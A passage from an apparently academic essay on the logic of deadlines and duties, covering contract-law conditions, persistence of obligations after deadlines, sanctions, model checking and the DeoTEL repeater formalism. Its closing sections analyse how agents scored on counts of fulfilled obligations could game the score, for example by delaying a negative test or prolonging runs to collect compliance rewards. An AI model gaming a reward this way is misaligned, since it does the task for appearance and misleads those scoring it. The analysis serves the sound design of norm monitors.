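Sometimes we want to keep the link to an event the agent can influence. Majumdar and colleagues do this by adding a requirement they call non-conflictingness. Whatever has happened so far, the system must leave the environment some way of meeting its own requirements. The robot may wait for the obstacle or pass in front of it, but it can't sit in the corner for ever. Their algorithm for building such controllers has the same asymptotic running time as the standard one.

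Non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened, so it isn't a property of a single trace. If no report or audit ever happens, the trace can be the same whether the head of department blocked the audit or the auditors went bankrupt, even though the two cases differ in what could have happened instead. A monitor that has only the record of events therefore can't check this requirement, and no rewording of the duty as a condition on traces can replace it.

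The requirement is also fairly weak, since it rules out blocking the audit permanently but not delaying it. A department can satisfy it while obstructing the auditors for ten years, as long as they always have some way to succeed later. This is the same problem as the smoker's "I will later", except that the department is postponing the auditors' success instead of its own.

Contract law has dealt with events under one party's control for much longer. Finkenauer (2012), in *Condition and Time Term*, explains that lawyers in the Roman tradition distinguish a time term, which is an event that is certain to happen, from a condition, which is an uncertain event. A person's death is normally a time term, although nobody knows the date, while passing an exam is a condition. This distinction is close to Broersen's between a deadline and a mere order of events. It also suggests that a deadline does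 not strictly need a fixed number of steps, since an event can be certain to happen without being scheduled.

Most European legal systems let the parties to a contract influence whether a condition is met, but not in bad faith. If the party who would lose by the event the condition depends on prevents it in bad faith, the law treats the event as having happened. Fauvarque-Cosson's (2009) *Draft Chapter on Conditional Obligations*, written for UNIDROIT's model rules on international commercial contracts, gives the example of a joint venture that binds one partner only if the local authority grants a building permit. The partner regrets the deal and deliberately leaves documents out of the application, so the permit isn't granted. That partner can't use the missing permit to escape the contract.

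In the finance department's case, the rule would treat an audit cancelled in bad faith as having taken place, so the report would have been due. Fauvarque-Cosson notes that the rule doesn't oblige a party to use all reasonable efforts to bring the condition about, so the head of department needn't help to arrange the audit and only has to not sabotage it.

English and Irish law reach a similar result in a different way. According to Finkenauer, they treat bad-faith interference as a breach of an unstated term of the contract. In terms of obligations, this adds a second duty, not to obstruct the audit. That duty resembles the duty not to burn the library book, except that it protects the deadline instead of the achievement.

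All of this depends on someone judging good faith. It is acceptable to cancel an audit because the building has flooded but not because the accounts are false, even though the audit is cancelled either way. A court can inquire into motives afterwards, but an automated agent would need the distinction in advance, and neither the branching-time logic nor the strategic logic contains anything that expresses it.

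### Ending a maintenance duty early

A maintenance duty ends with its relief condition, which the agent may also be able to influence. With φ for the condition to keep and ψ for the relief condition, Broersen's translation of maintenance duties into achievement duties is:

O(keep φ until ψ : ξ) = O(ψ ≤ ¬φ : ξ)

Suppose a babysitter must keep a child safe until the parents come home. In Broersen's form, the parents must come home no later than the first moment of danger. The sitter can delay or prevent danger by watching the child and keeping it away from the stairs. The sitter can also bring the parents home sooner by telephoning them at eight o'clock and falsely saying that the child has a fever. The duty ends when they arrive, so the sitter makes one phone call instead of watching the child all evening.

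The sitter gains by hastening the event, whereas the agent in the audit case gained by delaying it. Broersen's timed deadline doesn't carry over directly, because the deadline in this formula is the danger, which nobody would want to guarantee. The equivalent repair is to tie the relief condition to a fixed time, for example by agreeing that the sitter stays until midnight.

Early relief from a duty is often welcome. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, describe a borrower who must pay interest every year until repaying the principal. The borrower controls the relief condition, and repaying early is a normal way to end the duty, even if some lenders charge for it. Fauvarque-Cosson describes a factory that leases other premises for three years during a renovation, on terms that end the lease as soon as the renovation is finished.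 The factory would not abuse that contract by hurrying the builders. In an example from Mellema and Dignum, a rule against littering binds people from when they enter a plaza until they leave it. Anyone can end the duty by walking away, and no one would object unless that person then dropped their rubbish just outside.

Confidentiality agreements show the abuse more clearly. A recipient of secret information typically has to keep it secret until it becomes public. If the recipient publishes it in a newspaper, secrecy fails at the same moment the information becomes public. Since O(ψ ≤ ¬φ) requires only that relief come no later than the failure, publication doesn't violate the duty under this formula. Telling the secret to just one competitor would violate the duty, because the information still wouldn't be public.

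People who draft contracts know about this. The *Sample Mutual Non disclosure Agreement* releases the recipient from secrecy about information that is publicly available "through no fault of Recipient". Those last words prevent the recipient from bringing about the relief condition by leaking. The UNIDROIT principles apply the same idea generally. According to the text in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a party may not rely on a condition it brought about contrary to good faith and fair dealing. Under that rule, the sitter's invented fever wouldn't count as relief, but a real one would.

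At the extreme, the relief condition is the agent's own say-so, as in "keep this secret until you decide not to". Finkenauer reports that lawyers usually regard such a condition as invalid because the party hasn't committed to anything. They do accept conditions that depend on a separate act by one party, such as paying the last instalment on goods bought on credit. In the formula, the secrecy example becomes a duty to announce a decision before letting φ fail, which an agent can fulfil in a second.

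### Achievement or maintenance?

The traffic rule has this form. "Signal before you turn" is equivalent to "don't turn until you have signalled", a maintenance duty whose relief condition is signalling. Here nobody minds that drivers can meet the condition easily and immediately, because the rule's purpose is to get them to signal.

If one formula can express both kinds of duty, the difference between them seems to depend largely on which event the agent can affect. The table shows this for "ρ no later than δ".

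| The agent can affect | What the duty is like in practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| only ρ | an achievement duty: do it once | file the report by 1 March |
| only δ | a maintenance duty: keep preventing δ | keep the child safe until midnight |
| both | either, as the agent chooses | signal before turning; report before the audit |
| neither | nothing to decide | see that midnight comes before sunrise |

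In the second row, ρ is the arrival of midnight and δ is danger to the child. The loopholes come from the third row, where the agent can pick whichever event is easier to influence. If the rule-maker meant an achievement duty, fixing δ moves the case to the first row, and if the rule-maker meant a maintenance duty, fixing ρ moves it to the second row.

The early-relief loophole exists even without Broersen's reduction, which only makes it easier to see. The more usual definition, which *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) also uses, refers only to the interval in which the duty is in force and doesn't mention reaching ψ. But if that interval ends when the parents come home, the sitter who fetches them early still has a shorter interval to get through.

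The two kinds of duty still differ in what an agent has to be able to do. Broersen's "ought implies can" version applies only to an agent with a strategy for reaching ρ before δ. For the duty to keep a neighbour safe until a doctor arrives, which may never happen, this means getting the doctor to arrive while the neighbour is still safe. An agent that could keep the neighbour safe indefinitely, but can't summon the doctor, fails this test and so has no duty. No agent passes the test for a permanent duty such as "Never hurt your neighbour", because it has no relief condition to reach.

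Switching to the weak "until", which also counts an agent as able if it can keep the condition true for ever, would fix the neighbour case but give the wrong answer about the audit. A head of department who couldn't write the report, but could keep the auditors out for good, would now count as able to do what the duty requires. To choose between the two tests, the designer has to know whether the duty was meant as one of achievement or of maintenance, which the formula O(ρ ≤ δ) doesn't show.

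## The invoice and the wedding cake: after the deadline

The formulas for O(ρ ≤ δ) determine whether the agent is in violation when the deadline δ arrives, but not whether the agent must still do ρ afterwards. A customer who forgets to pay an invoice on time still has to pay it, but a baker who misses a wedding has no reason to deliver the cake a week later.

Governatori and colleagues built their 2007 typology of deadlines partly around this difference, because earlier logics that expressed a deadline with "until" left it out. They sort deadlines by four features: whether the rule creates an obligation or a permission, whether its condition must hold once or throughout, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether an unmet obligation persists after its deadline.

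### Three duties and their rules

The typology uses defeasible logic because that logic separates exceptions from violations. If a supplier withdraws an invoice, for example, a rule about withdrawn invoices can cancel the customer's duty to pay, and a customer who then doesn't pay has violated nothing. Most of the logic's rules are defeasible, meaning that they support their conclusions unless contrary evidence defeats them. A "defeater" is a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish one. Time in this logic is a finite series of instants, which we can take to be days, and the last is called *max*.

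Three rules describe an invoice that a customer must pay within 30 days:

- **Start.** If the invoice arrives on day *t*, the customer has a duty to pay from day *t* to *max*.
- **End.** If the customer has the duty and pays on some day, the duty does not hold on the next day. (This rule is a defeater.)
- **Violation.** If the invoice arrived on day *t* and the duty is still in force on day *t* + 31, there is a violation on that day.

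Suppose the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20. The start rule creates a duty from day 0, and the payment triggers the end rule, so the duty stops on day 21. On day 31 the violation rule has no duty to apply to, and the customer has complied.

If the customer never pays, nothing triggers the end rule. The duty is still in force on day 31, so the customer is in violation. The violation doesn't affect the duty, which holds on day 32 and every later day up to *max*.

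As printed, the end rule cancels the duty only for the single day after payment, so the duty would return on day 22. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) lets the cancellation run to *max*, and the invoice rule clearly should too. The rule also applies only while the duty is in force, so a customer who paid before the invoice arrived would still owe the money. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) deals with this by distinguishing "preemptive" obligations, which an agent can meet before they come into force, from non-preemptive ones. Paying an invoice is usually preemptive, since most suppliers would accept an early payment, while acknowledging a complaint is non-preemptive, since a company can't do it before receiving the complaint.

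The bank customer's duty to keep a positive balance for 30 days needs only two rules. One creates the duty from the day the account opens to the thirtieth day after. The other marks a violation on any day in that period when the balance isn't positive. No rule ends the duty early, because having a positive balance on day 5 doesn't release the customer from keeping one on day 6.

The baker's duty to deliver a wedding cake runs from the order to the wedding. Delivery ends the duty early, and the baker violates it if it is still in force when the wedding takes place. Since delivery takes effect only at the next instant, a cake that arrives on the morning of the wedding counts as late if each instant is a day, so whoever writes this rule should measure time in hours.

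| | Invoice | Bank balance | Wedding cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the invoice arrives | the account opens | the couple order the cake |
| What ends the duty | payment | the end of the 30 days | delivery or the wedding |
| When there is a violation | the customer still owes the money on day 31 | on each day without a positive balance | the baker still owes the cake at the wedding |

### Which deadlines end the duty

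The invoice's 30-day deadline appears only in the violation rule. It determines when the customer is at fault, but it doesn't limit the duty in time, because the duty lasts until the customer pays. The baker's duty is limited in time, because it ends at the wedding whether or not the cake has arrived. A contract's wording may not show this difference, since "within 30 days" and "before the wedding" both look like ordinary deadlines.

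Governatori and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions about the goal behind the deadline. A supplier can use the money on day 31 almost as well as on day 30, but wedding guests have no use for a cake after the party. English contract lawyers make a related distinction by asking whether time is "of the essence". If it is, the other party can normally end the contract as soon as performance is late.

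Payment obligations seem normally to persist after their deadline. Governatori and colleagues applied the typology to the rental agreement for a yacht berth in a Dutch marina, which one of them had signed as the renter. The renter had to pay within ten weekdays of receiving the invoice, and still owed any unpaid money after that. The marina had a maintenance obligation to keep the berth available from 1 April to 1 November. The researchers found no achievement obligations that lapsed at their deadline. One contract is thin evidence, though, and a berth rental has no event like a wedding that would make late performance useless.

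A regulation can also create a persistent duty by stating a requirement and its time limit in separate clauses. Governatori discusses an Australian code under which telephone companies must acknowledge complaints, and must acknowledge emailed complaints within two working days. A company that misses that deadline has violated the clause with the time limit, but the general clause still requires an acknowledgement. Governatori calls such a duty "perdurant", meaning that it remains in force after being violated.

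A maintenance obligation can survive a violation without surviving its deadline. Suppose a bank customer must keep a positive balance through day 30, but the balance is negative from day 20 onwards. The obligation survives the violation on day 20, and each further negative day is another violation, but the obligation still ends after day 30. An achievement obligation is violated at its deadline, so surviving the violation is the same as surviving the deadline.

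Some deadlines end permissions instead. In one example in the typology, customers may return a product within 30 days of delivery, after which the seller's duty to take it back lapses. In another, customers may have a negative balance for at most 30 consecutive days, after which their duty to keep a positive balance returns. The four features allow sixteen combinations, of which Governatori and colleagues think nine make sense. They rule out a maintenance obligation that persists after its deadline, for example, because such an obligation by definition ends at its deadline.

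Software that monitors duties has to track these differences. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows obligations through states such as fulfilled and violated. In one of its examples, a hospital doctor must sign a patient's diagnostic report within twelve hours of discharge. If the report is still unsigned after thirteen hours, the doctor has violated the obligation but should still sign it, because the patient presumably still needs the report. A monitor that stored only "violated" would not show this, since it would give the same result for a wedding cake that is no longer wanted.

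### Sanctions and their own deadlines

In these rules a violation is only a label, and a separate rule has to attach a consequence to it. Governatori and colleagues use a different consequence in each of their three examples. The late customer must pay a fine, which is a new obligation. The bank blocks the account, which requires nothing further from the customer. The baker's violation ends the couple's duty to pay for the cake.

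If the invoice is still unpaid on day 31, the duty to pay the fine starts that day and runs to *max*. The customer now has two duties, and neither has a future deadline. The violation rule for the invoice applied once, on day 31, and the fine has no violation rule. The customer can therefore answer every reminder with "I will later", as the smoker did. Governatori and colleagues note that legislators may need further deadlines to enforce sanctions, which leads to a "cascade" of obligations.

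A cascade can grow slowly or very fast, depending on its rules. Suppose each fine is £20, falls due 30 days after the violation that caused it, and leads to another fine if it is late. A customer who pays nothing misses deadlines on day 31, day 62 and so on, eleven times in the first year, and ends the year owing £220 in fines as well as the invoice. Now suppose that each missed deadline also gives the old duty a new 30-day deadline. Every unmet duty then produces a fine in every round, so the number of unmet duties doubles each time. After eleven rounds the customer owes 2,047 fines, or £40,940, as well as the invoice.

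A cascade also requires a logic that can represent several unmet duties at once. Mellema and Dignum found that their framework cannot have two obligations with different deadlines in force at the same time, which makes it hard to model a tenant who owes rent for more than one month.

A sanction that doesn't need the agent's cooperation, such as blocking the account, can end a cascade. But in the typology's example the block outlasts the duty it enforces. If the balance is negative from day 20 to day 30, the sanction rule blocks the account from day 20 to *max*. The duty ends after day 30, but paying money in doesn't unblock the account unless the bank adds a rule for lifting the block.

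The other way is for the agent to meet one of the later duties, if that makes up for the earlier failures. Governatori defines a violation as compensated if the agent meets all the duties the violation triggers, or makes up for missing them in the same way. On this recursive definition, someone can miss a duty, ignore the fine, pay a second fine for ignoring the first, and still count as compliant. Governatori also gives a stricter, non-recursive version, in which only meeting the first set of compensating duties counts. *Time and compensation mechanisms in checking legal compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) represents whole chains of such duties in a logic with explicit times, and meeting them still often leads to a legally acceptable situation. If the original duty is persistent, Governatori requires the agent to deal with it as well as pay the penalty.

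Some duties that follow a failure don't compensate for it. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* distinguishes a compensatory obligation, which arises from a violation and makes up for it, from a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when what ought to happen doesn't. In Chisholm's example, a man who ought to go and help his neighbours stays at home, so he ought not to tell them he is coming. Keeping quiet avoids a further wrong, but it doesn't make up for failing to help them.

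### Carrying an unmet duty to the next moment

The invoice rules make the duty persist by putting it in force on every day up to *max* from the start. Jan Broersen and Julien Brunel looked for a logic in which an unmet duty carries over from one moment to the next without such a rule. With X for "at the next moment", the property they wanted is roughly this:

(O F *pay* ∧ ¬*pay*) → X O F *pay*

If the customer ought to pay at some time and doesn't pay now, then at the next moment the customer still ought to pay at some time.

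The simplest way of combining temporal and deontic logic, called a product, doesn't guarantee this. In a product, an agent ought to do whatever happens in all the ideal histories, the courses of events in which everyone does what they should. The set of ideal histories stays the same as time passes. Suppose a customer has to pay once, by Wednesday. The customer pays on Monday in one ideal history, on Tuesday in another and on Wednesday in the third. On Monday morning, payment is still to come in all three, so the customer ought to pay.

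The customer then lets Monday pass without paying. On Tuesday, the three ideal histories still include the one in which the customer paid on Monday and has no payment left to make. It is therefore false that every ideal history includes a payment on Tuesday or later, so the duty disappears even though the customer has not paid.

Broersen and Brunel (2007) remedy this in *Preservation of obligations in a temporal and deontic framework* by considering only ideal histories that have the same past as the actual one. On Tuesday this excludes the history in which the customer paid on Monday. Payment is still to come in the other two, so the customer still ought to pay. On Wednesday only one ideal history is left, and the customer ought to pay that day.

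If Wednesday also passes without payment, no ideal history shares the customer's past. Broersen and Brunel find that obligations carry over from states where the agent violates no duty about the present moment. After such a violation, the logic switches to what they call a lower level of ideality, where duties depend on the best histories still possible.

In the second-best histories for the invoice, the customer pays late, so the duty to pay persists, while in those for the cake, the customer gets a refund and no cake, so the duty to deliver it lapses. The general semantics doesn't determine which histories are second best, so someone has to rank them. This is the same decision as choosing between *max* and the wedding in the typology's start rules.

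An unrelated violation can also remove the guarantee. A customer who parks illegally on Tuesday has left the ideal histories, just like one who misses the payment deadline on Wednesday. The duty to pay should survive a parking offence, but in this kind of logic it does so only if the second-best histories still include payment.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, has a similar restriction. Its logic ties a car's duties to its optimal actions. Suppose a car ought to reach the hard shoulder eventually but can't get there yet. It will still have that duty at the next moment if it acts optimally now, but otherwise the duty may disappear, because a different action may be best from its new position. The paper also gives a pattern that doesn't require optimal behaviour, though it holds only in some models. If a car ought to brake now or change lanes next, makes sure that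 it doesn't brake now, and will still be able to change lanes, then its next duty is to change lanes.

The same question arises when engineers verify security policies. If a system must delete a file within 30 days, for example, a tool that checks the system must still count the deletion as due on day 29. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* is motivated by this use and studies algorithms for logics of this kind.

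Debts involve more than one agent, but Broersen and Brunel's 2008 paper on how obligations carry over deals with only one, as Rong and Ding note. Rong and Ding's logic covers several agents but leaves open how norms persist. They suggest treating rights as tokens that agents keep by default and can transfer to one another. A supplier that sells an unpaid invoice to a debt collector would transfer such a token, and the customer's duty would continue but be owed to the debt collector.

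### Waiting out the deadline

A duty that lapses can give the agent a reason to wait. Suppose an invoice is for £500 and the fine for missing the deadline is £20. If the duty persists, a customer who misses the deadline pays £520 and gains only the use of the money in the meantime. If the duty lapsed after 30 days and left only the fine, the customer could pay £20 and keep the other £480. An agent that cares only about cost will comply with a lapsing duty only if the sanction is worse than complying. If the supplier notices one missed invoice in four, the fine would have to exceed £2,000 to make such an agent pay on time.

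The baker has a similar choice. Suppose the couple have agreed to pay £400 for the cake, and another customer offers £700 for different work that would take the same time. The baker would be better off taking that work, missing the wedding and losing the £400. If losing the fee counts as full compensation, a compliance checker based on Governatori's definition would accept this. The couple probably wouldn't, since they wanted a cake rather than a refund. They may also be able to claim damages, as Governatori and colleagues mention, and a large enough claim would remove the baker's incentive to miss the wedding.

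If the baker's duty persisted after the wedding, it would require a delivery that nobody wants. Damages are a better remedy, although it is hard to put a price on a wedding without a cake. Letting the duty to pay the invoice lapse is harder to justify, because the supplier would lose £500 that would have been just as useful a week later.

A persistent duty has a disadvantage, because it can bind the agent indefinitely. Under the invoice rules, only payment ends the duty, so a customer whose supplier has closed down and left nobody to pay is bound until *max* unless someone adds a rule for that case. Uncertainty has a similar effect, as it did with the groceries at the neighbour's door. A customer who wants to be surer that a transfer went through could check the account every day for years. The baker doesn't have this problem, because the wedding ends the duty even if the baker never finds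 out whether the courier delivered the cake.

The law often compromises by letting a debt persist after its due date but limiting how long the creditor has to enforce it. In England, a supplier generally has six years to sue for an unpaid invoice. This limit eventually frees the customer from the threat of being sued, but it also brings back the incentive to wait, since a customer who holds out for six years may never have to pay. Waiting that long is much riskier than waiting 30 days, because the supplier can sue at any time during those six years and may also claim interest.

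## The quarantine rule: duties in an automated reasoner

The rules for the invoice and the cake are written in a logic designed to describe when a duty starts and ends. Many engineers would rather write each duty as a plain temporal formula, because programs called model checkers can automatically test a system against such formulas. Logicians disagree about whether duties can be translated this way without losing their meaning.

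### The Privacy Act

Governatori argued against the translation in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, using a fictional Privacy Act based on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

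Suppose a company with no court order collects both kinds of information on Monday and destroys the personal information, unread, on Tuesday. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it, but doesn't mean the company was permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was still illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

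The translation uses G ("at all times") for prohibitions, since a prohibition applies at every moment. Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, and F ("at some time") is related to G in the same way, so F becomes the symbol for permission. Section 3 then turns into two formulas:

- G ¬*personal* → G ¬*medical*
- F *personal* → F *medical*

The first formula should mean that a company forbidden to collect personal information is also forbidden to collect medical information. Literally, it means that a company that never collects personal information never collects medical information either. This company collected personal information on Monday, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the company did with medical records. In effect, breaking one prohibition has removed the other. The second formula is true because the company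 collected both kinds of information. The formulas for the other two sections are also true, so a model checker would pass the company as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation and not in temporal logic. Being permitted to collect information is completely different from being about to collect it. They use no symbol for permission and instead describe the traces that break the law:

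F(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬F *destroyed*)))

The formula is true if at some time the company has no court order and either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never later destroys. The company collected medical records on Monday, so it is in violation. Two more formulas identify the fully compliant traces and the "weakly compliant" ones, in which the company collects personal information illegally but always destroys it. Every trace falls into exactly one of the three classes.

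Their formula sets no date for the destruction, so a company that keeps the files can say "we'll destroy them later", as the smoker did. Alechina and colleagues mention in a footnote that a real law would have a time limit.

Governatori had already conceded that the example defeats only one translation. He also foresaw that someone could work out which traces are legal and then write formulas that match them, but he thought this useless because a person would have to do all the legal reasoning first. This objection is weak for a law of three short sections but becomes serious if the law runs to a thousand pages.

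Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni later found, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that each side was partly right. They prove that no temporal formula can stand for "ought". Suppose a formula stood for "you ought to pay" and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation would then stand for "you need not pay". Nobody can violate that, so every trace complies with it, including one in which you do pay. Both the formula and its negation would then be true of that trace, which is impossible.

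The proof doesn't affect formulas that only describe compliant traces, as Alechina's do. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that writes such descriptions from a list of rules, which partly answers Governatori's complaint about the work of writing them. But the descriptions deal poorly with duties that arise from a violation. In a standard example, you ought not to kill, but if you do, you ought to kill gently. If the description includes only traces with no violations, nobody kills in any of them, so the second duty has no effect. If it also includes traces in which meeting the second duty makes up for violating the first, gentle murder is acceptable. The second approach suits the Privacy Act, where destroying the files does make amends, but it is absurd for murder.

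### Repeaters

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, keep a separate symbol for "ought" and combine it with temporal operators in a logic called DeoTEL. It builds on answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a program called a solver finds the sets of conclusions that the rules support. Their main example has three rules:

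- **A.** Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a later test is negative.
- **B.** Anyone who is already in quarantine when they test positive must report the quarantine before that negative test.
- **C.** Someone who is breaking the duty to quarantine must not report being in quarantine.

Rule A creates a maintenance obligation that lasts until a negative test. Rule B creates an achievement obligation with the same test as its deadline. Like the duty of Chisholm's man not to tell his neighbours he is coming, Rule C applies only to someone who is failing in another duty.

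DeoTEL builds the two longer duties out of momentary demands of the form "you ought to do this now". A device called a repeater carries a duty from one moment to the next. It is a label with some content and a list of stopping conditions, and two rules govern it:

- **Derivation.** While the repeater is in force, its content holds.
- **Propagation.** If the repeater is in force now and no stopping condition holds now, it is also in force at the next moment, unless something cancels it there.

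With the stopping conditions in curly brackets, ∨ for "or" and δ for the deadline or relief condition, the definitions are:

Maintain *l* until δ = Rep{δ}(O *l*)

Achieve *l* by δ = Rep{δ, *l*}((δ ∨ *l*) → O *l*)

The content of the maintenance obligation is "you ought to do *l* now", so the demand to be in quarantine applies anew each day. A stopping condition only prevents the repeater from reaching the next day, so the demand still applies on the day of the negative test.

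The achievement obligation is conditional: "if this is the deadline, or if you are doing *l* now, then you ought to do *l* now". A demand therefore arises only on the day of the deadline or on a day when the person reports, and so meets it at once. This means that on a Tuesday before the deadline, you ought to report only if you do report that day. That may seem odd, but a demand that applied every day would be worse, because each day of waiting would count as a violation even though the person still had time.

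An achievement obligation of this kind ends at its deadline even if nobody has met it, so it fits the wedding cake example better than the invoice example. For the invoice, a programmer could remove δ from the stopping conditions, which would keep the duty in force until the customer paid.

### Four days in quarantine

Suppose a patient tests positive on Monday while in quarantine, goes out on Wednesday and Thursday, and tests negative on Thursday. The table shows what the three rules require if the patient hasn't reported the quarantine by then.

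| Day | What happens | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | positive test, in quarantine | fulfilled | no demand yet | doesn't apply |
| Tuesday | in quarantine | fulfilled | no demand yet | doesn't apply |
| Wednesday | out of quarantine | violated | no demand yet | must not report |
| Thursday | negative test, out of quarantine | violated | must report | must not report |

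Thursday is the patient's last chance to report, so rule B requires a report, but the patient is out of quarantine, so rule C forbids one. The patient will violate one of these rules either way. A report on Tuesday would have avoided this conflict, because the demand would have arisen and been met on a day when rule C didn't apply, and the duty would have ended that day. The patient would still have broken quarantine twice.

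Under Rule B, the patient had no reason to prefer Tuesday to Thursday. Waiting was a mistake only because another duty came into force in the meantime. Any agent that acts only on the demands currently in force would do nothing about the report until Thursday, and would then face two demands and be unable to meet both. To avoid such conflicts, an agent also has to look at the repeaters, which show what it will eventually have to do. Even then, it can't safely leave the report until the day before the deadline, because patients don't know in advance which test will be negative.

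By Wednesday the patient can't put things right just by reporting, because rule C already forbids reporting. But the patient could go back into quarantine on Thursday and report from there. Rule C would no longer apply, and the only violation would be Wednesday's.

In standard deontic logic, an act that is both obligatory and forbidden is a contradiction, so the conflicting demands on Thursday would make the whole set of rules inconsistent. DeoTEL allows the two demands to coexist if the trace settles whether the patient reports, because one of them is then violated. Similarly, in the gentle murder case, the killer has violated the duty not to kill, so that duty can coexist with the duty to kill gently. If nothing in the program settles whether the patient reports on Thursday, however, the solver rejects the trace. Soldà and colleagues suggest requiring every trace to include either the report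 or its absence. The solver can then work out the violations in each case, but neither rule B nor rule C takes priority, so the rules don't determine what the patient should do.

The duty to quarantine continues after its first violation, like the bank customer's duty to keep a positive balance. Going out on Wednesday isn't one of the repeater's stopping conditions, so the demand applies again on Thursday. A patient who returns to quarantine that day has one violation instead of two.

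Soldà and colleagues add a fourth rule, under which violating the quarantine triggers a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month. The duty to pay is a single label, which is either in force or not, so Thursday's violation triggers a duty that is already in force. A patient who waits until Friday can settle both violations with one payment, while a patient who pays on Wednesday owes another fine on Thursday. Soldà and colleagues don't discuss this incentive to finish breaking the quarantine before paying. A programmer could remove it by giving each day's fine its own label.

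The patient can also avoid the reporting deadline by never taking another test. The patient then never has to report, just as a department that blocks the audit never has to file its report. But without a negative test the quarantine never ends, which gives a patient who obeys rule A a good reason to take the test. This won't persuade a patient who is already ignoring the quarantine.

### Cancelling a duty

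Duties sometimes end for reasons unrelated to what the agent has done. In another rule from Soldà and colleagues, the end of a lockdown cancels both the duty to quarantine and the duty to report. The rule denies the two repeaters, which stops them from propagating.

If the lockdown ends on Wednesday, neither repeater reaches Wednesday. The patient can go out without violating rule A, so rule C doesn't apply, and the negative test on Thursday produces no demand to report. The duty to report has ended without being fulfilled or violated. But if the patient had also gone out on Tuesday, that would still be a violation, and the duty to pay the fine would remain because it has its own repeater.

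Cancelling a duty does not repeal the rule that created it. Rule A is still in the program after Wednesday, so anyone who tests positive on Friday has to go into quarantine even though the lockdown is over. A positive test on Wednesday itself causes a worse problem, because rule A starts the repeater on the same day that the other rule denies it, and the solver finds no consistent set of conclusions. The programmer can fix both cases by making rule A apply only during a lockdown.

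An exception interrupts a duty without ending it. DeoTEL has a version of the maintenance obligation that gives way to any explicit permission to do otherwise. Suppose an emergency on Tuesday gives the patient permission to go out until it is over. The demand to be in quarantine disappears for that time, but the repeater keeps running. If the emergency ends on Wednesday, the permission still covers that day, and the demand returns on Thursday if the patient still hasn't tested negative. If the duty had been cancelled instead, the demand would return only if the patient tested positive again.

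### One payment, twelve duties

DeoTEL's repeaters also prevent a problem with counting duties. Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2013), in *Temporal deontic action logic for the verification of compliance to norms*, instead put a whole temporal formula inside the "ought", as in "it is obligatory that you pay by the end of January". Soldà and colleagues object that this creates duties nobody stated. If you pay by the end of January, you have also paid by the end of February and every later month. So in a logic where a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever follows from it, the January duty implies all the later ones. The philosopher Alf Ross had raised a similar puzzle about a duty to send a letter, which seems to imply a duty to send it or burn it.

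Suppose a system tracks a deadline at the end of each month from January to December. A customer who pays on 10 January fulfils twelve obligations with one payment. If the system tracked a deadline on every day from 31 January to 31 December, the same payment would fulfil 335 in an ordinary year. An agent scored on the number of obligations it fulfils would therefore have an inflated score, and the more deadlines the system tracked, the more inflated the score would be.

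The inflation is also uneven. With monthly deadlines, an invoice due at the end of November produces only two obligations, so the agent would get six times as much credit for paying the January invoice, even if both were for the same amount. The score would also be far too high for late payers. A customer who pays the January invoice on 10 March misses two deadlines and meets the ten from March to December, so the record shows ten obligations fulfilled and two violated, even though the customer violated the only obligation in the original agreement.

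Violations multiply in the same way. By the end of December, a customer who never pays has twelve violations from one invoice. The count rises every month, a little like interest charged at a rate nobody chose.

One payment still fulfils the customer's duty, so the duty is as limited in content as before. But an agent working from the score has a reason to prefer whichever duties happen to imply the most others.

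DeoTEL avoids the problem because it treats "achieve payment by January" and "achieve payment by February" as separate labels, neither of which follows from the other. The January duty produces one demand, which the customer either fulfils or violates. Soldà and colleagues acknowledge a disadvantage: DeoTEL can derive few temporal duties. For example, it does not derive the obvious conclusion that a customer with a January deadline must pay by the end of February.

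Some inferences of this kind are useful. Mellema and Dignum regret that, in their framework, a duty to do two things before a deadline doesn't split into a duty to do each. An agent that must sign a contract and return it by Friday could plan more easily by treating these as two tasks. But splitting the duty would also increase the number of duties counted. A sensible compromise might be to let a system derive duties freely for planning, but score it only on those that someone stated.

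DeoTEL can still produce counts that are too high or too low. Soldà and colleagues show how to add a rule that quarantine counts as confinement, so anyone who must be in quarantine must also be in confinement. With that rule, each day at home fulfils two demands instead of one. But if a tenant must pay both the rent and the electricity bill, and the program calls both acts "pay", a single demand covers both duties and the count is too low.

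Maintenance obligations raise a further difficulty because they apply at every step. Ten days in quarantine give ten fulfilments, while the report gives only one, so an agent scored on fulfilments would gain by delaying its negative test. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) instead treats quarantine as a ban on leaving the house for 15 days after a positive test. In that model, one act can fulfil an obligation, but one instance of refraining doesn't fulfil a prohibition, so a day at home doesn't count as a fulfilment by itself. The patient also can't lengthen the 15 days. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the same incentive in learning agents, which may prolong a run to collect more rewards for compliance, and penalises violations instead.

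### What a solver can handle

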